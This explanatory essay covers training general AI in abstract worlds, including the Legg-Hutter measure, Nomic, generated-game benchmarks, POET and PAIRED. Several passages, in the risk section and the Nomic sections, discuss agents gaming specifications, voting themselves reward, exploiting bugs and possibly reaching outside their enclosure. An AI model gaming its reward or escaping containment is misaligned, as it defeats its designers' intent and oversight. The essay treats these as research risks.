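# Training general intelligence in abstract environments cut off from the real world

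## What an abstract training world is, and why general ability might come from one

An abstract environment is a training world, or a source of training data, that is made entirely of rules or programs and contains nothing copied from the real world. Examples include chess, mazes that a computer generates anew for each attempt, and streams of symbols printed by short random programs. AI researchers have long used such environments to build systems that play particular games well. A more ambitious idea is that a system trained in them could learn to handle many kinds of unfamiliar problems without ever being given any facts about people, places or physics.

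The idea appeals for two reasons. Today's language models learn from human writing, which is in limited supply, whereas a program can produce new worlds for as long as it runs. A system that knows nothing about the real world might also be less able to do harm in it.

### How such systems learn

Many of these systems use reinforcement learning. A program called the agent receives an observation from its environment, picks an action, and then receives a new observation and a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. To do this, the agent must sometimes try actions that look poor to find out what they do. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, note that agents train mostly in simulation because collecting experience in the real world is slow and expensive and can be dangerous. In games,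 the agent often plays against copies of itself (self-play), so its opponent improves as fast as it does.

Pretraining is a long first phase of learning from broad data, before any training for a particular job. In this phase, a language model predicts the next piece of a text, usually one that people wrote. The same method can use sequences from a simple algorithm instead, though these may not help the model.

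Transfer is a gain on one kind of task that comes from training on another. The strictest test is zero-shot, where the system faces a task it has had no training on. The hopes for abstract worlds depend on transfer, since few people need a system that is good only at invented games.

### Three things that "disconnected" can mean

A system can be isolated from the real world in two ways. Isolation of knowledge means that no facts about the real world enter its training. Isolation of channels means that the running system exchanges no information with the outside except what its operators allow. Either can exist without the other. For example, a language model on a computer with no network connection has still been trained on a vast amount of text about people, and a chess program on a public website exchanges moves with strangers but has been trained only on chess.

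People also use the phrase for a system whose design assumes nothing about the real world, which is a much harder condition to meet. A neural network that compares neighbouring pixels before distant ones has an assumption about pictures built into it. A designer who fills an invented world with solid objects, gravity and rivals gives the system some of the expectations of a creature on Earth, even if it never trains on a recorded image or sentence.

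### A measure in which reality plays no part

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gathered expert definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one idea, the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. They then wrote that idea as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in the set E

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score, and π is the agent, a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. An environment μ is a similar rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. The set E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity,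 the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while an irregular string of the same length almost always has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity.

Their Two Coins Game shows what an environment looks like. The agent guesses how many heads will come up on two 50-cent coins and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are so biased that each lands heads more than two times in three, an agent that notices will switch to guessing two, which then wins more often than guessing one. (To fit the formula, the prizes would have to shrink from round to round so that their sum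 stayed below 1.)

Infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight, so some must count for more, and the choice of weights needs a justification. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next. The same weights underlie Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the weights.

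The measure ranks simple agents reasonably well. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess, which carries a small weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations scores higher, because it can exploit a little structure in almost any environment. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI scores highest. It weights every environment consistent with its history by that environment's simplicity, then picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general.

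The formula makes abstract worlds look sufficient because it has no term for whether an environment is real. Our own universe, if a computer could in principle simulate it, is one of infinitely many members of E, and the members with the most weight are tiny invented worlds. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating an agent's score by generating random programs, treating each as an environment, and testing the agent in it. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to develop a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Using these random environments for training instead of testing would give a way to produce a general agent without having to collect any environments.

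The recipe has gaps, though. An environment that takes a thousand bits to describe can add at most 2^(−1000) to the score. An agent could therefore score almost the maximum and still be helpless in an office or a kitchen, whose full description presumably takes far more than a thousand bits. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms, given how much of the brain serves the human senses. They also admit that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. This matters in practice for anyone who trains on random programs, because the choice of programming language determines which worlds are short to write and therefore common.

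### No free lunch, and general over what?

The No Free Lunch theorems seem to rule out training general intelligence in an abstract world. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) restates his result from the 1990s that every learning algorithm performs equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems. Suppose a learner has seen some examples with yes-or-no labels and must now label three new ones. There are eight ways to label the three, all consistent with the examples already seen. If all eight are equally likely, any answer the learner gives for an item will be right in four cases and wrong in four. Wolpert points out that, on this average, a scientist who tests several methods on held-out data and deliberately keeps the worst will do as well as one who keeps the best.

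Legg and Hutter reply that their measure does not use a uniform distribution. This is correct, but it does not answer Wolpert's point, and he does not recommend a uniform distribution either. He argues that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems it will actually meet, and that knowing only that this distribution is uneven is not enough to choose an algorithm. He makes the same complaint about an attempt to refute the theorems with algorithmic information theory, the field to which Kolmogorov complexity belongs, because it assumes one particular distribution under which some algorithms do better.

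Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give some evidence in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems lean towards simplicity. They used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets to well below the size that random labels would need. They also rearranged tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into the form of images and fed them to networks built for computer vision. The networks still generalised, although the "images" had no spatial structure. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, favoured number sequences with short descriptions, and so did language models with random, untrained weights. One learner with a preference for simple patterns can thus serve many fields. This is encouraging for abstract worlds, since simple programs produce many simple patterns, but it does not show that practice on such patterns adds much to the preference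 an untrained network already has.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, goes further and disagrees with Legg and Hutter by name. He argues that intelligence can be general only over some range of tasks, and that "universal" intelligence is not a coherent goal. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness, yet the fittest person alive could not function on the surface of Venus. Human thought has similar limits. People are good at packing flat shapes together, much worse at packing solid ones, and practically helpless in four dimensions. They can find nearly the shortest route through a handful of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest mechanical rules at finding the longest.

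If Chollet is right, a designer of training worlds must first specify the range of tasks over which the agent should be general. These will usually be tasks that people care about, and an invented world then helps only to the extent that it shares structure with them. He thinks human learning is efficient because infants start with expectations about objects, agents, small numbers and space, and he wants engineers to build these expectations into general AI systems by hand. That approach is nearly the opposite of a design free of real-world assumptions. Jiang and colleagues offer a workable definition of generality relative to a set of tasks. System A is more general than system B, for a given set, if A passes more of the tasks and does at least as well as B on every other task that B passes.

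Chollet also warns that a program with unlimited training data can reach high skill with hardly any ability to generalise, by storing a dense sample of situations and looking up the nearest one. This is especially relevant to abstract environments, because they can generate unlimited data. Testing the program on new levels from the same generator does not rule this out, since new samples from a known source require only what he calls local generalisation. Success on tasks from outside the generator would be much better evidence of general ability.

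### Worlds that keep teaching

A fixed training world eventually has nothing new for an agent to learn. Jiang and colleagues observe that even a simulator with many adjustable settings can provide only experiences within the domain it was built to simulate. This limit matters more if the big world hypothesis is right and reality is vastly larger than any agent that must learn it. Researchers therefore look for processes that keep producing new and useful challenges, a property they call open-endedness.

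Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be designs, game strategies or whole worlds. The observer keeps a statistical model of the sequence and tries to predict what comes later. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the artifacts up to time t. The definition then has two conditions, with errors averaged over chance:

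- Novelty: for every t and every later T there is a still later T′ such that ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: for every T, and any two earlier times t < t′, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

A system is open-ended for an observer if two conditions hold. First, if the observer stops learning, it will always meet something more surprising later. Second, the observer predicts any given artifact better after studying more of the history.

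For a student elsewhere, the papers of a good research laboratory meet both conditions, novelty and learnability. Someone who knows only Newton's mechanics finds Maxwell's equations hard to foresee and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers makes each later one less surprising. A television showing random noise fails on novelty, because the expected error stops rising once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, even though individual pictures remain unpredictable. If somebody keeps switching the set to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, there is novelty but no learnability, because past pictures no longer help the observer predict future ones. Noughts and crosses also fails on novelty for anyone who has worked out perfect play, since no later strategy can surprise them. Hughes and colleagues make the same point with Go and an imaginary oracle who already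 knows the perfect strategy.

A system can be open-ended without being general. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, counts as open-ended for human experts, who could learn from its strategies and still lose to later ones, but self-play at Go will not by itself lead to new science. Hughes and colleagues add that people find the program's strategies new and instructive largely because people invented the game. An abstract world made without human input might forever produce things that are novel and learnable to some observer but interest nobody.

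### Easy paths and hard paths

Training may fail to produce a generally intelligent agent even in a world rich enough that such an agent would do best. Common methods improve a network in small steps, each in the direction that lowers its current error, and they can get stuck on a narrow trick that no small step improves. This problem is central to a 2020 essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Under the easy paths hypothesis, there are many environments where general intelligence far outperforms the alternatives and ordinary training can produce it. Under the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, and most worlds, even complicated ones with many separate tasks, leave the learner with specialised skills. The Legg-Hutter formula doesn't address this problem, because it scores a finished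 agent regardless of how training could produce it.

Ngo thinks hard paths should be taken seriously, mainly because past predictions about games were wrong. People once expected that a machine would need broad intelligence to master chess, then Go, then the video game StarCraft. Each time, the result was a machine that was good only at the game. Humans are the obvious counterexample, since they became generally intelligent in surroundings that nobody designed for that purpose. Ngo answers that this is a selection effect, because only creatures that became intelligent can ask how it happened. Even if only one planet in a trillion had the right conditions, its inhabitants would find that their own environment had been sufficient. Human intelligence may have depended on a combination of many conditions, including a long childhood, large groups, cooked food and nimble fingers.

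He also proposes a thought experiment in which some animal species get as many neurons as humans have, without adding weight or using more energy. Their bodies stay the same, and their brains evolve for roughly a hundred million years. If easy paths were common, many of these species should eventually do advanced mathematics. Ngo expects that most would not, because they lack hands, language or social interaction. Nobody can run this experiment, and he acknowledges that even the imagined result would be hard to interpret, because other animals share ancestry, and perhaps some crucial traits, with us.

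In the discussion beneath the essay, Ngo later agreed that GPT-3 was a reason to think the environment matters less than he had supposed. But GPT-3's environment was an enormous amount of human writing, which already contained people's concepts and much of their reasoning. Its success suggests that human text may offer an easy path to general ability, though it is little evidence about worlds without such text.

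### Thought without senses

Some philosophers and AI writers would raise a more basic objection, that abstract thought itself depends on sensory experience. Programmers, for example, use the words "queue" and "stack", which bring to mind people waiting in line and plates in a pile. Perhaps all of mathematics depends on experience in this way, and a mind that had never seen or touched anything could manipulate symbols but not understand them.

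In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) defends the possibility of "pure thinkers", beings that think but have no senses. He discusses Zoe, a character the philosopher Kriegel invented to argue that conscious thought is possible without sensory experience. Chalmers argues that a pure thinker's thoughts can get their content from inference, meaning the way each thought leads to and follows from others, and that such thoughts can be true or false in the full sense. He grants that some opponents will refuse to call this thinking. Strong externalists, for example, hold that what a thought is about depends on the thinker's ties to its surroundings.

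The reply seems good as far as it goes. Humans first got their concepts through the senses, but that does not show that every mind must. Still, the possibility of a pure thinker is no evidence that any known training method would produce one, and a pure thinker would presumably never learn what red looks like. The objection also applies more strongly to a network trained on random symbol sequences, which neither sees nor moves, than to an agent in a generated three-dimensional world, which does both even though what it sees is invented.

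### Capability and risk

The remaining questions are how much ability training in an abstract environment produces on tasks outside it, and how much danger the isolation removes. Experiments can answer the first if they compare the system with a similar one that had no such training. Test scores help very little with the second, which depends on what the system could work out about the world beyond its training, what its operators let in and out, and what it would do with a connection if it got one.

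General ability includes the ability to learn new things quickly, so the better such training works, the less time the system is likely to remain ignorant of the real world once it meets it. Hughes and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent carries a competent but unintended goal into new situations, and specification gaming, in which it earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend, among the dangers of open-ended agents. Both can arise inside a game, without any contact with the real world.

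## Nomic: a game whose rules the players rewrite

In Nomic, changing the rules is a move in the game, whereas chess players reach new positions under rules that stay the same. The philosopher Peter Suber invented Nomic in 1982, and it appeared that June in Douglas Hofstadter's column in *Scientific American*. Suber was interested in legal systems, where legislators pass laws under rules that they can also change, a problem he treats at length in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990). He did not design the game for machines, but it looks like a ready-made source of training environments, since the players create new ones as they change the rules.

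### The rules and the vote

Suber's *Nomic* sets out 29 starting rules. Sixteen begin as "immutable" and thirteen as mutable, and an immutable rule wins any conflict with a mutable one. Players can still change an immutable rule in two steps. They first vote unanimously to make it mutable, which Suber calls transmutation, and then amend it like any other. Even rule 101, which obliges players to obey the rules, can be changed this way. A German philosopher wrote to Suber urging him to make that rule impossible to amend. Suber replied that he had included it so that players could amend it, and that they "deserve what they get" if they do.

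On each turn a player proposes one rule change, everyone votes on it, and the player then throws a die and adds the result to their score. The first to reach 100 points wins. At first a proposal needs a unanimous vote, but after two full rounds a simple majority is enough, unless the players have already changed that rule. A player whose proposal fails loses ten points. Once proposals can pass without a unanimous vote, anyone who votes against one that passes gains ten. Suber deliberately made the die throw dull so that players would soon replace it with something they liked better.

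Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are playing. Ana opens by proposing that rule changes should need only a simple majority from now on. The old rule still applies to her proposal, so she needs all three votes, and she gets them. The change takes effect as soon as the vote ends. She then rolls a 4 and has 4 points.

Ben then proposes that the die count double. Ana votes for the proposal and Cleo votes against it. One turn earlier Cleo's vote would have defeated it, but now it passes by two to one. Cleo gets ten points for voting against it, and Ben throws a 3, which counts as 6.

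Cleo proposes to make rule 112 mutable. Under this immutable rule, winning must consist of reaching some number of points. Ana votes for the proposal and Ben votes against it. Two votes out of three would be enough to pass an ordinary amendment, but rule 109 requires a unanimous vote for every transmutation, and Ana's amendment cannot override rule 109 because it is immutable. The proposal fails, and Cleo loses the ten points she has just gained. She then throws a 5, which counts as 10.

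The players could remove this protection too. If all three agreed once to make rule 109 mutable, any two of them could then rewrite it to let a majority make any other protected rule mutable.

When players disagree about whether a move is legal, the player who took the previous turn becomes the Judge, and only a unanimous vote of the other players can overrule the verdict. If the rules are unclear or don't cover a case, the Judge must consider the custom and spirit of the game. If a move seems equally legal and illegal, or no further move is possible, the first player who cannot complete a turn wins. A player can therefore win by paradox, by getting a harmless-looking rule adopted and then using it to create one of these situations. Suber reports that many players prefer this to collecting points.

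### Nomic as a training ground

The starting rules fill only a few pages, but players can vote to turn the game into almost anything, such as an auction, a card game or a parliament with a president. In *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of novelty. Variation is change under fixed rules, innovation is a change in the rules, and transformation is a change in the language used to state them. They count a system as open-ended only if it keeps producing innovation and transformation. A chess match produces only variation, while every proposal adopted in Nomic is an innovation. Nomic players could also produce a transformation, for example by voting to write all future rules as equations.

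The game also rewards reasoning about other players. To pass a proposal, a player has to predict what the others will accept and what they will overlook. Because of the bonus for dissent, a voter often does best by voting against a proposal that passes anyway, but if everybody tries this, the proposal fails. For games by mail or computer, Suber replaced the die with a score for popularity. This score gives players a numerical reward for writing rules, of the kind reinforcement learning needs. The first proposal earns up to ten points in proportion to its share of the votes, and the maximum rises by one with each later proposal.

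Nomic's description is short only for somebody who reads English. A program that ran the game faithfully would have to decide what counts as "destructive of play" or as the spirit of the game, and interpreting these phrases takes a great deal of human experience. Under Kolmogorov complexity, that knowledge is part of the environment's description and makes it enormous. A language model could act as Judge, but it would bring human text into the training. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes a system called RuleForge, in which one agent looks for cases on which reasonable interpreters disagree while another amends the rules or adds rules about rules. A similar procedure might make Nomic's wording less ambiguous, but the interpreters would still need to know English.

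A second difficulty is that players can rewrite the reward. Rule 112 fixes points as the way to win but lets players change how many they need and how they earn them. If designers trained agents on their scores in the game, the agents could vote themselves points. The designers could instead set a fixed reward for winning outside the game, where players couldn't amend it. Even then, two of three players could toss a coin and vote the winner of the toss enough points to end the game at once.

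The rules don't favour rich games over trivial ones either. Players can clutter the rules until every turn is a formality, and Suber leaves open whether they could permanently abolish the power to amend. Players can also vote without debating. In simulated societies of language models reported by Fortune (2026), agents running on Claude cast 332 votes in favour of 58 proposals, an approval rate of 98%. Agents running on Gemini and Grok agreed on about 55–85% of issues, and a society of mixed models disagreed most. These agents had habits from earlier training, so they are weak evidence about agents that learn only by playing. Still, they suggest that a group of copies, which self-play normally uses, may be a poor choice for Nomic.

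### Rules written as code

A program could replace the Judge if the rules were themselves code. Suber warned that a program that tracks the game must be as easy to change as the rules, or it will slow play. He also warned that a programmer who picks one reading of a vague rule takes over the Judge's job, even in small matters such as computing scores or deciding whose turn it is. Hill (2018), in *The Game of Nomic*, describes a month-long game in a chat group that grew from 12 rules to more than 80. The bot Hill had written for the bookkeeping kept getting out of sync with them. He eventually designed a programming language, Nomsu, to be readable and good at accepting changes to its own code while running.

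In *Automated Nomic*, the programmer Jeff Kaufman (2019) proposed replacing the game's written rules with a shared program. Players submit changes to the program, and its current version determines whether a change is accepted and whether anyone has won. The code is the only statement of the rules, so nobody needs to judge what a rule means.

The first game began with a single rule, which required every player to approve every change. *Nomic Report* (2019), Kaufman's account of the first week, shows the players amending the amendment procedure much as Ana does. They worried that an absent player could block everything, so they added a rule that after three days without a change, the number of approvals needed would fall by one each day. With nine players, collecting approvals was still tedious, so they switched to a two-thirds majority, provided that no one objected.

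The game ended through a bug, which Kaufman explains in *Nomic Report III* (2019). The players had adopted a points system that guaranteed a win at 100,000 points, and they allowed transfers between players who consented. No rule prevented a balance from going below zero. Kaufman and another player tossed a coin, and the loser transferred more than 100,000 points he did not have to the winner. Kaufman realised afterwards that any player could have won alone by adding a fake account and transferring points from it.

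According to *Nomic Game 2* (2019), the winner of the second game exploited the software that stored and combined the changes, rather than a flaw in the players' scoring rules. She used it to influence a supposedly random number that decided who won. Kaufman had proposed the vulnerable change himself, hoping to use the trick, and had left it in place after wrongly concluding that it would not work. He found another scoring loophole in the third game (*Nomic Game 3*).

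Code thus settles every dispute about meaning, but it makes mistakes as binding as intended rules. A learning agent might well find that searching for bugs is the easiest way to get reward, which would teach it more about programs than about making good rules. Some of the winning moves also relied on facts about the hosting service, which was never part of the game. This matters for isolation of channels, because agents that write code for a real computer to run might be able to affect things outside the game. Abramsky and colleagues describe how genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection, runs inside an enclosure that altered code cannot reach beyond. A coded Nomic for machines would need a similar enclosure.

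An untrained agent would have a more basic problem, because random typing almost never produces a valid change to a program, and the agent couldn't learn which changes are useful until it could make valid ones.

### NomicLaw

No one seems to have published an attempt to train an agent from scratch on Nomic, whether with rules in English or in code. The closest experiment, *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), used language models that had already learned from human text. The models drafted laws for four invented cases about AI, including a self-driving car collision and a dispute over an AI-composed symphony. In each of five rounds, every model proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one proposal, possibly its own. A winning proposal earned 10 points, and each model got 5 if the vote was tied or undecided.

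The players were ten open models, including DeepSeek-R1, Llama2, Llama3, Qwen3 and several versions of Gemma and Phi4. Hota and Jokinen ran each case six times with all ten models playing together, which gave 120 rounds. They also ran each case once for each model, with five copies of that model as the players.

At the mixed table, DeepSeek-R1 won 21 rounds, Llama2 won 16, and Gemma3 and Llama3 won one each. The other 30 rounds had no winner. Models at this table voted for themselves in 3–44% of rounds. When each model played against copies of itself, Llama2 voted for itself in 87% of rounds and Qwen3 in 74%. When copies had the chance to vote for a player that had supported them in the previous round, they did so 45% of the time, compared with 16% at the mixed table. Copies also used a narrower range of arguments, mostly appeals to justice or the rule of law.

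Hota and Jokinen attribute these differences to the mixture of models, but group size also differed, with five players in each group of copies and ten in the mixed group. A player choosing at random would pick itself twice as often in a group of five as in a group of ten, and would return another player's vote more often. The share of possible voting links that players used is reported as 0.25 for copies and 0.11 for the mixed group. These values are 1/4 and 1/9, which follow from each player casting one vote in groups of those sizes. Llama2's 87% is far too high for group size to explain, so the mixture probably has an effect too, but a fair test would use groups of equal size.

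More importantly for abstract training, NomicLaw's procedure never changes, so it is not a game of self-amendment. Hota and Jokinen list the lack of amendment cycles among its limits. Nothing updated the models' weights, so they did not learn from playing. They debated cars, discrimination and music using knowledge they already had. We can therefore learn something about how trained models bargain over rules from the experiment, but not whether such bargaining would make an untrained system intelligent.

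### Games that change, invent or hide their rules

The puzzle game *Baba Is You* needs no Judge because its rule language is so small. Its rules are short sentences on the board made of word blocks, such as WALL IS STOP, and the player changes them by pushing the blocks. Breaking up that sentence lets the player walk through walls. Abramsky and colleagues mention it as a program, somewhat less complex than Nomic, that changes rules "at least at one level". The player can change what walls do but not how blocks combine into rules, and there are no opponents to persuade.

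A language model can also invent whole games. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, used OpenAI's o1 model to write 1,000 two-player games, first as rulebooks and then as code, for $1,162. They then trained a separate agent for each game with a million steps of self-play. Only 126 games, called gg-bench, passed their checks for crashes, endless matches and opponents too hard or too similar in strength to be useful. Combat games fell from 31.1% of the collection to 9.4% after this filtering, while number games rose from 20.3% to 36.7%, probably because they are easier to program correctly. Filtering automatically generated environments for playability can therefore make them less varied.

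Verma and colleagues then had language models play against the trained agents. They chose agents that could be beaten; another saved version of the same agent won 91% of matches against them on average. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and similar models won only 7–9% of their matches. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, won 31–36%. These models date from early 2025, and current ones are much stronger. Still, the result shows that an agent with no knowledge of the world can outplay a language model after brief practice at a single small game. Each agent had learned only its own game, so this is the narrow skill that Chollet and Ngo warn about. The games also contained human ideas, such as players casting elemental spells at each other, because a model trained on human writing had invented them.

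In *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026), players have to discover rules that stay fixed. They start each of its 70 hand-built text games without being told the rules or the goal. In one game, a barrier is too wide for the only bridge available. A player who experiments in the game's sandbox finds that building the bridge while standing on a certain symbol makes it three times as long.

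At least one person beat each game on a first attempt. Claude Opus 5 won 50 games, the most of any model that Battleday and colleagues tested on the full set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18. When they gave Gemini a short description of the rules, it won 69. Gemini had mainly struggled to find the rules, and following them was easy. This is a mild warning about Nomic, where players can read the rules and have to foresee their consequences, but seldom have to discover the rules themselves.

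Scores have risen quickly since. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games. Astra won 19 at its highest reasoning setting with no added tools. It won all 21 with the paper's software, also called Schema, which had the model write its theory of each game as a program, check that program against everything observed so far, use it to plan, and stop as soon as a prediction failed. Clark, in *Import AI 469*, had guessed that AI would reach human parity on the benchmark by the middle of 2027. AI reached parity on the public games in September 2026, and Gemini's similar scores on public and private games suggest that the public ones are not unusually easy.

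DiG-bench shows that a system trained on human text can work out the laws of an invented world, but not whether training in invented worlds could have produced that ability. Some of the games even rely on the ordinary meanings of words, such as one in which lilies grow only on the graves of roses.

### Can an environment reward the design of learners?

Nomic rewards its players for designing games. In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Samuel Alexander asks whether an environment could reward an agent for designing other learning agents. He is replying to "Reward is enough", in which David Silver and colleagues conjectured that good enough reinforcement learning agents could lead to artificial general intelligence. Alexander argues that people can design reinforcement learning agents, so a general intelligence should be able to as well, and the conjecture therefore requires some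 environment that teaches this skill. Showing that agents can learn chess, then design agents that learn chess, then design designers of such agents, would always leave another level to show.

His candidate is an environment called M_f, where f is a function that takes an agent and returns a number for how good it is. It repeats four steps:

1. It picks a number k.
2. It asks the parent agent to type, in k keystrokes, the code of a child agent and a proof that the code really is an agent.
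3. It measures the child with f, or assigns −1 if the submission is invalid.
4. It pays that number to the parent as reward.

The fixed k removes the parent's incentive to hurry. Suppose a child worth 1 point takes 10 keystrokes, while anything better takes at least 100 and is worth at most 2. Without a fixed length, the parent would earn most by typing the 1-point child over and over. The proof is needed because a faulty child might run forever, so the measurement would never finish, and no general procedure can determine from a program's code whether it will halt.

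The outcome then depends on f, because if f measures the wrong thing, M_f will produce agents that are good at the wrong thing. The best-known candidate for f is the Legg-Hutter score, which would have to be approximated in practice. In Nomic, the other players' votes play the role of f. They are easy to count but measure only what those players will accept.

Alexander also rejects a shortcut in which the environment rewards the parent for typing out one particular agent's code. He argues that this would reward copying rather than ingenuity, just as drilling one fixed sequence of moves does not teach chess. Another objection is that an agent might learn to design agents as a step towards a different reward. He answers that a clever agent might find a way around that step, so only rewarding agent design directly gives any assurance that the agent will learn it.

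He suggests running existing learning agents in M_f to see what they produce, but doubts that the results would be dramatic. His own illustration gives one reason for doubt: the parent types gibberish for many turns before it produces a valid child by luck, and that child only repeats a single action. A language model would skip this stage because it can already write the code for a learning agent. But it learned to do this from code that people wrote, so its success would not show whether reward alone could teach the skill to an agent that starts from nothing.

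## POET and PAIRED: programs that invent their own training worlds

Alexander's environment would reward an agent for building learners. Researchers have made more progress with the reverse, in which a program builds environments for a learner. The program has to keep finding problems that the learner can almost solve, because the learner gains nothing from problems it has mastered and very little from problems that are far too hard. Researchers call such a sequence of training tasks a curriculum.

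Two simple ways for a program to generate training worlds tend to fail. If it scatters walls on a grid at random, it produces fields of loose blocks and almost never a maze. If it earns reward whenever the learner fails, it soon walls in the goal, leaving the learner nothing to learn from. POET and PAIRED avoid these problems in different ways.

### POET: breeding obstacle courses

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that evolves obstacle courses and trains a separate walker for each one. The walker is a simulated two-dimensional robot with two legs and motors at its hips and knees. A small neural network controls it, using ten distance sensors and 14 numbers about the robot's posture and movement. Five settings describe a course: the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness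 of the ground. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting and for effort, and loses 100 for falling. A course counts as solved if the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points.

POET starts with a single pair, a flat course and a walker with random weights. It then does three things over and over:

1. **It makes new courses.** A course may have offspring once its own walker scores 200 on it. POET copies the course and changes some of the settings, for example by making the gaps 0.4 units wider. It keeps the copy only if the walker that would start there scores between 50 and 300. A lower score means that the course is too hard for now, and a higher one that it is too easy. Courses unlike the existing ones get priority.
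2. **It trains each walker on its own course.** The training method, called evolution strategies, scores 512 slightly altered copies of the network and shifts the weights towards the copies that did well.
3. **It tries walkers on each other's courses.** If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

At most 20 courses are active at a time, and the oldest drop out to make room.

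Copying walkers between courses can help in unexpected ways. In one run, the walker on a flat course had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET created a child of that course with small stumps and put a copy of the walker on it. The copy kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied it back to the flat course, which didn't require standing. After more training there, it scored 349. Wang and colleagues separately trained the original crouching walker for 3,000 iterations, and it reached only 309.

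To test whether the detours were necessary, Wang and colleagues took hard courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers on them from scratch, using the same training method and making five attempts per course. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, far below the required 230. The walkers had learned to stop at the first serious obstacle, which avoids the penalty for falling, and small improvements to that strategy could not get them out of it. One lowered a foot to the bottom of a gap and balanced there until time ran out.

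A more demanding comparison used a ready-made curriculum that started on flat ground and raised the settings step by step towards the target course. It had as many training steps as POET had spent on the target and its ancestors. Wang and colleagues graded courses by how many of three thresholds they passed, for stumps, gaps and roughness. The curriculum often solved courses that passed one threshold, but fell well short on those that passed two or three. POET itself solved no course in the hardest class when the researchers switched off copying between courses.

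These comparisons favour POET, because every target was a course that POET had already solved. They show that indirect training can solve courses that direct training fails to solve, but not that POET could solve a course somebody picked in advance, and Wang and colleagues say that it cannot guarantee this. POET also needed a lot of computing, about ten days per run on 256 processor cores, and it produced a collection of specialists, each trained for its own course.

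### PAIRED: rewarding regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, object that POET relies on hand-picked score thresholds, and that the work on it did not examine whether its agents cope better with new environments. Their own method, PAIRED, replaces the thresholds with a second agent. It trains three networks together: the learner, the second agent, and a generator that chooses the settings of each world. The two agents face the same world, and PAIRED calculates

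Regret(θ) = U(second agent, θ) − U(learner, θ)

Here θ stands for the settings of the world, such as the positions of the walls, and U is the total reward an agent collects there, with later rewards counting for less. The generator and the second agent receive the regret as their reward, and the learner receives the negative of the regret. By definition, regret compares the learner with the best possible agent, but nobody knows how well that agent would do, so PAIRED uses the second agent instead.

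Suppose an agent gets 1 point for reaching the goal, minus 0.01 for each step it takes, and nothing if it fails. (To keep the sums simple, later rewards count in full.) The generator can build four worlds:

| World | Second agent | Learner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room, goal 10 steps away | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short maze, 20 steps | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long maze, 50 steps | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
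| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator rewarded for the learner's failures would do equally well with any of the last three worlds. As soon as the learner made progress in the mazes, the walled-in goal would become the best choice. Under regret, that world earns the generator nothing, because the second agent fails there too. The short maze earns the most, and it is also the easiest world that the learner cannot yet solve. Once the learner can get through it in 20 steps, the regret there drops to 0 and the long maze becomes the best choice. Without the penalty per step, both mazes would earn the generator 1 point, so the reward would not favor starting with the easier one.

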